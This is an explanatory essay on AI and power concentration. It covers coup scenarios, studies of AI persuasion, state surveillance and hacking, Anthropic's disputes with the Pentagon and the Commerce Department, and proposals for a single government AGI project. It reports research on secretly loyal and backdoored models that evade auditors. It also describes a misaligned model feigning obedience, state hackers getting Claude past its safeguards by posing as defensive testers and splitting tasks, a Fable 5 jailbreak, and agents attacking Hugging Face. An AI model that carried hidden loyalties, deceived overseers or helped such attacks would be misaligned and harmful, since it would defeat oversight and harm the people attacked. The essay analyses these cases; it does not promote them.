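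Access to a model's internals does seem to help. Lamerton and Roger describe an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which some teams hid an objective in a model and others searched for it. Tools for examining the model's internals could recover the objective, but asking the model never worked under realistic conditions. Lamerton and Roger also describe work by Hubinger and colleagues, who found that a hidden trigger can survive safety training, and by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who detected models with such triggers using fairly simple internal measurements.

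These experiments fall far short of showing that AI could be used to stage a coup. Encouraging an extremist is much easier for a model than waiting for years inside a military network and recognising the right moment to act. Lamerton and Roger also had no colleagues to deceive, so their experiments did not test whether someone could plant a loyalty in a prominent model without anyone else in the company noticing. Forethought judged in 2025 that this would be very difficult.

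### A president's route and a chief executive's

In Davidson's simplest scenario for a head of state, which requires no brilliant strategy, tension with China leads the United States to rush autonomous weapons into service. For a coup to be possible, the weapons must be able to replace human soldiers, though perhaps only a few battalions. The president insists that the weapons obey him without checking whether his orders are legal. Critics object that he could use them to stage a coup, so he gets his way only if Congress, the courts and the generals give in. Some might do so because they fear war, and others because they fear the same treatment as the last people who opposed him.

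The president then gradually starts to ignore the limits on his power. When people protest, he sends drones to clear the streets, a job that human soldiers might have refused. For this to succeed, the human troops must not intervene. Singh's theory suggests they might stay out if each officer thought the others had accepted the new situation. Finally, the president replaces uncooperative officials with AI, which must be good enough to keep the government running.

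Robot soldiers are probably the least likely part of this scenario before the end of 2031, but a president could get some of the way to seizing power without them. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they don't have the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could watch far more people and enforce minor laws against opponents while ignoring the same offences by friends. This seems much more plausible in the near term than robot soldiers because it requires only software and a leader who already has a lot of power.

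Forethought's scenario for a company leader needs far more to go right:

1. The company's AI takes over its AI research, and progress speeds up enormously. The speed-up must be large enough that no rival can keep pace.
2. The AI learns to do other work, including physical work. The company replaces all its employees, takes in trillions of dollars, and builds factories and general-purpose robots. Robotics must improve a great deal, and investors, suppliers and regulators must let one company grow this large.
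3. The government tries to break the company up, so the chief executive orders the robots to build an army of tiny drones. The models must obey, and the company must finish the weapons before anyone outside can stop it.
4. The drones disable key officials and patrol the capital, and the chief executive declares himself head of state. The national armed forces must be unable or unwilling to take the capital back.

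Each step is conceivable, but it would be remarkable for all of them to happen within five years. The chief executive starts without troops or any legal right to use force. The government has both, and it could see him building the vast industrial base he needs.

A company leader could seize power more easily if the AI in military weapons were secretly loyal to him, because the army would buy the weapons and he would only have to give the order. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, asked why arms manufacturers don't already stage coups. Davidson knew of none that had. He explained that their weapons need soldiers to operate them, and that armies buy from several companies, which would all have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and if one company's AI designed most of the weapons, that company wouldn't need to conspire with others. But an army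 can anticipate this and buy from more than one supplier, so this kind of coup depends on careless procurement as well as on technology.

### Could a company sway its users instead?

A company leader might be able to seize power without weapons if the company's chatbot could change how people vote. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasive AI models are in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In most of the experiments, people in Britain rated a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

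The models were more persuasive than every group of people they were tested against. They moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary people did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. They also beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

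The models' main advantage seems to be that they write a lot, quickly. They averaged 294 words a message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human speed and length, it no longer outperformed the debaters, who had by then spent two sessions practising against the AI. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people were bad at telling them apart.

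When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Any effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months.

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to have the conversation. A company that wanted to influence its users secretly would have to do it while they were asking for other things, such as recipes or help with a spreadsheet. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something close to this with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that argued against each person's view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive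 conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. A one-point shift could decide a very close election, but this shift was in opinion about an economic policy, not in how people voted. A company would also need a large share of voters to discuss the right subject with its chatbot without anyone exposing the scheme. The two studies are compatible because AI can be very persuasive when people pay attention to an argument, and people who use a chatbot for other things mostly don't.

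Evidence from outside the laboratory is similar. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that campaigns in the 2026 American midterms spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this, yet polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Too many other things affect an election for this to prove much. More directly, when one campaign had chatbots text voters, only 1.7% replied. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks the hard part is getting people's attention. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 for each voter it wins over, including the cost of reaching people, against $100 for traditional campaigning. A saving of that size would help a campaign but would hardly enable anyone to seize power.

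AI companies might still gain influence less directly. If every campaign and lobby group relied on AI to argue its case, the companies could favour one side by choosing which positions their models would defend. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this would be a problem even if everyone had equal access to the models. Some companies' models are already more persuasive than others. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that frontier models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least. A company that ran both a social network and a chatbot could also change what people see on the network. Tadepalli deliberately leaves that possibility out of his argument, and none of these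 experiments tested it.

### Reasons to doubt the coup argument

States still make the law and control most of the physical force. A government can arrest a chief executive, seize a data centre or cut off its electricity. These powers are a strong reason to doubt that a company could carry out a coup, at least until armies depend on machines that a company could secretly control or hack. They don't protect against heads of state, who command the police and the army. Over the next five years, officials therefore look considerably more dangerous than company leaders as potential coup plotters, although they would probably need a company's AI models.

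Competition between AI projects is another safeguard. If one company's models helped a plotter, other companies could use theirs to uncover the plot or defend the systems under attack. Forethought agrees that several evenly matched projects are safer than one, but it doubts that this balance will last, because of automated research, rising costs and the possibility that a government will merge the projects. Competition would also do little to stop a president with an obedient army, because competing companies could all sell him robots that followed his orders.

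Models might refuse to help with a coup. In one respect they could be better than human soldiers, because a refusal trained into a model goes into every copy. But whoever controls the training can usually remove the refusal. Developers already run versions without safeguards for testing, and in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack that they recognised as wrong. A plotter could also divide the work into legal research, lobbying and security testing, none of which looks like a coup. Refusals are probably more useful against an official who has to use a company's model as supplied than against the company's own chief executive.

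A sensible plotter who expected that an AI might keep the power it seized would not use it for a coup. Davidson replies that the plotter may not expect this. A misaligned model that seemed obedient could carry out the coup and remove the new ruler later, so the country would suffer both a human coup and an AI takeover. He also accepts that a would-be dictator could hand the army over to AI with more confidence if everyone knew that researchers had solved alignment. Better alignment research is still worth having, but it cannot stop a coup by someone whom the AI is correctly obeying.

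Forethought suspects that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity came along, so it thinks that even safeguards a determined leader could remove would prevent some attempts. On AXRP, Davidson ranked AI-enabled coups above terrorism with AI-designed diseases, though he said he had not thought about the comparison in depth. He reasoned that very few people want to kill everyone and those few tend to have little money or equipment, whereas many people want more power and some of them will be running AI companies and governments.

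Sharing advanced AI more widely would make exclusive access less likely, but it could also let a smaller group carry out a coup that relies on hacking. Plotters who wanted to knock out a government's communications used to need a team of skilled hackers, any of whom might reveal the plot. A model that finds and exploits security flaws by itself could replace most of that team. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a few officers with access to the best hacking tools break into the AI system that the armed forces use for strategic advice. They then use it to tell every unit that the coup already has broad support, creating the expectation that Singh considers decisive. If such tools were widely available, the plotters wouldn't need special clearance to use them.

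Defenders could use the same tools to find the flaws first. Anthropic gave them a head start with Claude Mythos by limiting early access largely to its own staff and selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, which could use it to secure their systems. This works if they can fix the flaws before other people get comparable models, but it means a private company is choosing which institutions to protect in the meantime.

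## What have governments done with frontier AI so far?

Governments already use AI to watch people, break into computers and support military operations. In 2026 the American government also used its legal powers against Anthropic, first because the company would not drop two limits on military use and later because officials thought its newest models were unsafe to share with foreigners. None of these actions comes close to a coup. The evidence is uneven because Americans fight such disputes in open court, while much of what outsiders know about China comes from leaks.

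### Watching everyone

The best-documented system is in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. Police there use a platform that combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phone searches and personal records, and flags people for officers to investigate. In *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police app and found that grounds for suspicion included using too much electricity and often avoiding the front door. According to the China Cables, government documents published that year by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the platform flagged more than 24,000 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and officials sent more than 15,000 of them to camps.

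That was years before ChatGPT, so it shows what a state will do with AI surveillance but little about frontier models. There is less evidence about those. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts that seemed to have links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to track Uyghurs and others whom the police considered high-risk. Somebody evidently wanted such a system, but the request doesn't show that anyone built it.

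Democracies limit government surveillance by law, but the limits have large gaps. The European Union's AI Act restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, but it has exceptions for serious crimes and doesn't apply to national security work. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to get a long record of someone's movements from a phone company. Yet American intelligence agencies have acknowledged buying data about people from commercial brokers without a warrant. These laws mostly govern how officials collect information and do much less to limit how thoroughly they may analyse what they already hold.

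For most of history that gap mattered little, because people had to do the analysis. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff and even more informants for a population of around 16 million, and still couldn't follow everyone. If a government wanted to read 10,000 words a day of messages and posts from each of 340 million people, it would need some 28 million officers, since an officer reading at a normal speed would get through about 12 people's words in a working day. If a model could read 750,000 words for a dollar, the same job would cost about $1.7 billion a year, which many governments could afford.

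If the model wrongly flagged one person in a thousand, it would produce 340,000 false suspects, and a government that cared about them would still need staff to check each case. Cheap surveillance is most useful to the states that are least careful with it, because they can skip this checking, and Xinjiang suggests that such states will tolerate many mistakes.

### Hacking for the state

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed what it called the first reported espionage campaign run largely by AI. The company was highly confident that the hackers worked for the Chinese state. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

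The hackers told Claude that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests, and split the operation into steps that each looked harmless. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude sometimes made things up, claiming to have found passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as secret, so the hackers had to check its results.

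Some security researchers doubted the account, partly because Anthropic published none of the technical evidence others would need to verify it. The company has an interest in showing that its models are powerful and that it catches people who abuse them, but it seems unlikely to have invented an admission that a foreign intelligence operation used its product for espionage.

Most reports of state hackers using AI are less dramatic. In February 2026 Google said that North Korean hackers had used its Gemini models to research targets and that a Chinese group had used them to analyse software flaws. Google said it had seen no breakthrough in these groups' abilities. American agencies may have been doing similar things, since the Pentagon's terms for using Claude in January 2026 allowed offensive hacking, but what they did with that permission isn't public.

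AI's role is most disputed in the largest theft. In late October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and the FBI blamed a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including fake job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the tool belonged to Binance and that the thieves could have done everything else without AI.

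Segal's argument is persuasive. The FBI had already blamed the same group for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, so North Korea didn't need frontier models to rob exchanges on a huge scale. The Binance theft is strong evidence that states can do great damage by hacking, but weaker evidence that AI has made them much better at it. It also suggests that companies give hackers new ways in when they let AI tools access valuable systems.

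### Anthropic's two refusals

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's terms throughout barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill people without a human decision. These limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

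In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow every lawful use. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law wasn't enough. He also offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

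The Department of War thought that it, rather than a private company, should decide what was safe for its own tools to do. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. In the strategy he issued that day, quoted in *When the Court Said Orwellian*, he ranked the risks of moving too slowly above those of "imperfect alignment".

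The distrust grew after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, apparently the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the negotiations, wrote that this made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Anthropic suggested that it was a misunderstanding, and Amodei assured the department that the company did not object to that use.

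On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the clause. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential. Anthropic refused on February 26.

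The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and said no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal decision on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said they were "very close".

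### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two laws. One, section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions made under it.

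In California, Judge Lin blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the section 3252 label on March 26, and the government appealed a week later, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation*. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other label, reasoning that one company's financial losses mattered less than the risk of judges managing how the military gets AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

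Lin gave her final ruling on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, had denied the company a fair hearing beforehand and had misused section 3252. Her main evidence was that the government had hardly acted as if it feared sabotage. Officials had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude and kept negotiating a contract after applying the label, and the White House had discussed working with the company on Claude Mythos in April. By then the government had also largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude once it was running on military systems, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque.

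On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its use, and the majority held that the person's motive doesn't matter. Anthropic shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version, and the military can't use old versions forever. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate" had to mean something deceptive because it was listed with words like "sabotage", and that the law did not cover a contractor who was open about its restrictions.

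The rulings conflict largely because they involved different statutes, and the majority said it did not dispute Lin's reading of section 3252. But the judges also disagreed about why Hegseth acted. Lin thought he wanted to make an example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit thought he acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term he considered essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). He could easily have had both motives. The contract dispute explains why the department would stop buying Claude, but not why it would ban all military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

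The label under the 2018 law remains in force, so the military and its contractors can't use Claude in the department's systems. Lin's ruling was also still in effect after the September decision, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the decision threatened all defence contractors. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

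A win might come too late for Anthropic to recover much of the business. By September, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### Did the Pentagon have a point?

The government's case is better than Trump's and Hegseth's angry posts made it look. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, and few people would want a company to decide which lawful military operations go ahead. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

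Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit, which no commander could accept in the middle of an attack. The D.C. Circuit also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. One known case seems minor, though. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

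The department's fear of hidden behaviour is more reasonable than Lin allowed. Michael warned that Claude might contain biases or backdoors that the military couldn't see. Lin replied that the department tests each new model before using it and had not explained why those tests would fail. But in Lamerton and Roger's experiments with secretly loyal models, auditors mostly failed to find the loyalty by questioning the models, which suggests why the department's tests might fail too. A military that depends on one company's AI should worry about this, and Forethought's scenario for a company-led coup starts with such a dependence.

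The fear applies to every supplier. A company that planned to plant a secret loyalty would presumably sign whatever contract the Pentagon offered. Anthropic had stated its limits openly, and the department had granted it a Top Secret facility clearance while those limits were in place. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that in May the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the D.C. Circuit that the main problem was trust and that Anthropic might add new limits later. Lin agreed that the department was free to choose another supplier, and these concerns are a sensible reason to do so, but they are a poor reason to treat an American company like a hostile foreign agent.

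### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. Both ran on the same underlying system, but Fable 5 was open to the public and had safeguards that blocked its strongest hacking abilities, while Mythos 5 went mostly to vetted organisations. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees.

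The order did not mention American customers, but they lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 kept running. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, says this is the first known time the United States has used export controls against a particular frontier model. Earlier controls mainly covered chips and other hardware.

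The letter gave no details of the threat. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that officials told Anthropic they had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method worked only in one narrow case and that people could get similar results from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The company argued that if the government recalled every model with a flaw like this, nobody could release a new one.

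Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for the Trump administration, couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, but called it "cartoonish" either way. He found it absurd to block British users from American models while favouring the sale of advanced chips to China. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, feared that the order would push Chinese-born researchers to leave American laboratories.

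Others thought Anthropic had invited the policy. The company had said that the first Mythos model was too dangerous for general release, and the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus remarked that a firm that keeps describing its product as a munition shouldn't be surprised when a government believes it. But he also pointed out that past attempts to control software exports had mostly failed. Ball guessed that some people worried about extinction from AI, perhaps including Anthropic staff, might welcome anything that slowed development.

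In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 18 days after Anthropic had withdrawn the models, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. According to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), Anthropic promised to give the government early access to future models and to assign research teams to the government's concerns.

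Spite alone doesn't explain the order very well. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI had no comparable feud with the Pentagon. Officials were also right to worry about what these models could do, as OpenAI's agents showed a few weeks later by breaking into Hugging Face. But the way officials acted was much harder to defend than their reasons. They sent an unexplained letter on a Friday evening, which fell far short of the process Anthropic itself supports, in which the government could block unsafe releases under procedures set out in law and based on technical facts.

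### A danger and a check

The Fable order is good evidence that a government can still control an AI company. Within hours of receiving a single letter, Anthropic withdrew a product that it says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, even though it publicly disagreed with the order. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who fears a coup by a chief executive.

Limits on foreign customers offer less protection against accidents. They would not have stopped most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which ran on an internal research model. Officials can act quickly against a product they know about, but they can't check a company's internal work unless they know what is happening there.

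In the Pentagon dispute, by contrast, a company tried to restrain the state. Anthropic's refusal forced a public argument about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on its side. But it probably did little to limit what the military could do, since one company's refusal is a weak safeguard if the government can buy a similar model elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. OpenAI said the deal included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as theatre in a leaked memo.

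The worst fears about the American government remain unproven. Lin's account contains no finding that officials used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous killing. The department was fighting for permission to use the model for any lawful purpose. Lin did find that officials punished Anthropic for criticising them, which is worrying in itself because the same officials can switch off its products. Bove notes that Anthropic faced this threat as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

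Courts can restrain a government that abuses such powers, but they take time. Lin's first injunction came 27 days after Trump's post, which is fast for a federal case. The Fable order lasted 18 days, less time than that injunction took.

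## Would a single government project be safer than competing companies?

The American government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 with one letter, but no government is publicly known to have trained a frontier model. Some people want to replace the competing companies with a single project run by the United States or a group of allies, because they expect it to be more careful, harder to steal from and answerable to voters.

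Governments can fund AI, direct it or own it. A government that only funds AI pays others to develop it. One that directs AI tells developers what to build, whom to serve or when to stop, and it can do this without paying them. A government owns a model when it holds the weights itself and decides who may use them.

### What governments are building

The largest American effort is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the mission, which aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Federal agencies have committed about $5 billion to it (Washenko 2026, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*). By October 2026 the mission had 297 projects, and the latest large awards include projects to simulate a fusion device and design enzymes (Department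 of Energy 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*). Nearly all of this is funding, and $5 billion is small by the industry's standards, since Anthropic spent almost twice that on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

One part of Genesis comes closer to government ownership of a model. In August the Department of Energy (2026) announced Genesis-Science-1, a model for scientific work that it is developing with Arcee, an American company. Argonne National Laboratory's *About Genesis-Science-1* explains that government laboratories may need to run a model on their own machines, keep one version for years and avoid permanent dependence on an outside service. The Pentagon had just run into problems with such dependence. But the department plans to release the weights to everyone, so it will own a copy without controlling who else uses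 the model.

The government also lacks the chips to compete. Solstice, a supercomputer that the department announced in 2025, is meant to have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If each has about two and a half times the computing power of an H100, Solstice would have roughly a seventh of the capacity OpenAI could use at the end of 2025. According to DeepTech's *美国AI4S战略进入实施阶段，能源部牵头打造“创世纪”开放科学大模型* (2026), the White House acknowledges in its own science report that the skill to build frontier models is mostly held by a few companies. A classified effort could still grow out of Genesis. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that a week after the Genesis launch, the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons asked for information on "transformational AI capabilities for national security".

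In June 2026 Trump also said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Sam Altman was reportedly suggesting that each leading company give a 5% stake to American public funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House by early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). A 5% stake wouldn't let the government decide how a company trains its models, but it would give the government a conflict of interest, because it would profit from the success of a company it is supposed to regulate.

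China's government is a much bigger investor. It has a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, a little over $8 billion. In October an official said the fund had already backed good projects, but didn't name them or give amounts (战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026)). DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, took money from some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions in a round of nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Company records from November list the state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Telecom among its investors (Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026)).

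DeepSeek still isn't a state laboratory. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) describes how its founder, Liang Wenfeng, secured his control of the company by leading its earlier funding round himself. But Beijing hardly needs to own shares to give companies orders, since China's National Intelligence Law already requires them to help its intelligence services. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) goes further and treats the spread of Chinese open-weight models as a deliberate state strategy. The evidence of state funding is strong, but funding alone doesn't show that officials choose what each company releases.

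Switzerland has the clearest case of public ownership. Two of its public universities and the national supercomputing centre released a model called Apertus in September 2025. The main multinational project is OpenEuroLLM, in which about 20 European organisations share a budget of €37.4 million. Both projects are far from the frontier. OpenEuroLLM's entire budget would have covered about half a day of Anthropic's computing costs in the third quarter of 2026.

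### Where the idea of one project came from

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would be running some kind of project to build superhuman AI. He thought the companies' security was far too weak to keep Chinese spies out, and that no start-up should be in charge of something so powerful. He expected the government to work through the companies, much as the Pentagon works with arms makers, and he expected the main researchers to move to a secure site.

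In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach human-level AI its top recommendation. The plan, quoted in MeriTalk's *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), was to give long-term contracts and funding to leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. In the real Manhattan Project, the government owned the factories and the bombs, whereas the commission was proposing to fund a race among private companies and to some extent direct it, which might have made them race harder.

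Two years later, Congress has not created such a programme. Trump's order likened the urgency and ambition of Genesis to those of the Manhattan Project, but Genesis mostly funds science. Aschenbrenner's deadline hasn't passed, so he may yet be right, but for now the government is still a customer and occasional adversary of the companies.

The proposal also has new supporters on the left. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't hold. He wants the state to take over the companies and pay their owners little compensation.

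### The case for merging the companies

A single American project would have no domestic rival, so it would not face the pressure that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause. It could spend a month investigating a strange test result without losing customers. A single project would also mean fewer separate attempts to build dangerous systems, and each attempt carries some chance that the developer gets alignment wrong.

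Merging the developers could also lengthen the US lead over China. The five American developers in Epoch AI's estimates together had about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, 3.6 times OpenAI's total. Much of that hardware was being used to serve customers, so the gain for research would be smaller. A project with a comfortable lead could use some of that time for safety work if its leaders wanted to.

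A single project would have fewer buildings, networks and employees to protect than several competing companies. The government could vet the staff and have its intelligence agencies look for spies. The project could also keep its best models off the internet entirely, which is hard for a company that has to sell them.

A government project would also, in principle, be more accountable to the public. It would answer to voters, and Congress could question its officials and cut its budget. Shareholders can remove some chief executives, but they don't represent the public. The Manhattan Project weakens this argument. Harry Truman led the Senate's investigation of war spending, but he backed off when the Secretary of War asked him not to look into the project. He got a full briefing only after he became president, less than four months before the first bomb fell.

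### The case against

Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, examined these arguments for Forethought and found most of them weaker than they first appear. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. They agree that a single project would end racing between Western companies, but think it could either ease or intensify the race with China. If the merged project pulled far ahead, its leaders might feel able to slow down. But China might take the merger as proof that the United States was making an all-out effort to build AGI, and do the same. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also make the project slower than the companies it replaced.

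Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively guesses that centralising would be bad, mainly because it would concentrate power, though it describes the overall balance as very unclear. Several companies with similar models can check one another, and a government that owns none of them can check them all. With one project, the same few people would control the best AI and the only institution strong enough to stop its misuse. This would make it much easier to get exclusive access to the best AI, one of the main routes to a coup that Forethought identifies.

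A single project is also a single point of failure. If its researchers trusted a monitoring method that didn't work, nobody else would be using a different one. No supplier could publicly refuse an order, as Anthropic did, and an employee of a classified project who objected to the same order might go to prison for telling anyone.

Other states might attack a single government project before it succeeded. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that a country would sabotage a rival that was close to building AI that would give it a decisive advantage. It would start by hacking the rival's training runs and, as a last resort, attack its data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured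 destruction. The project would be hard to keep secret, because satellites can see a huge data centre's heat and power supply.

This is a reasonable warning about trying to dominate other countries with AI, but a weaker argument against government ownership. China would have nearly as much reason to sabotage a private company with the same lead, particularly one that worked closely with the Pentagon, though a national project would make the intention to dominate clearer and put more of the targets in one place. No state is known to have sabotaged another's training run, so nobody knows how much provocation it would take.

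### One project or four

The table compares a single American project with three or four competing companies under ordinary government oversight.

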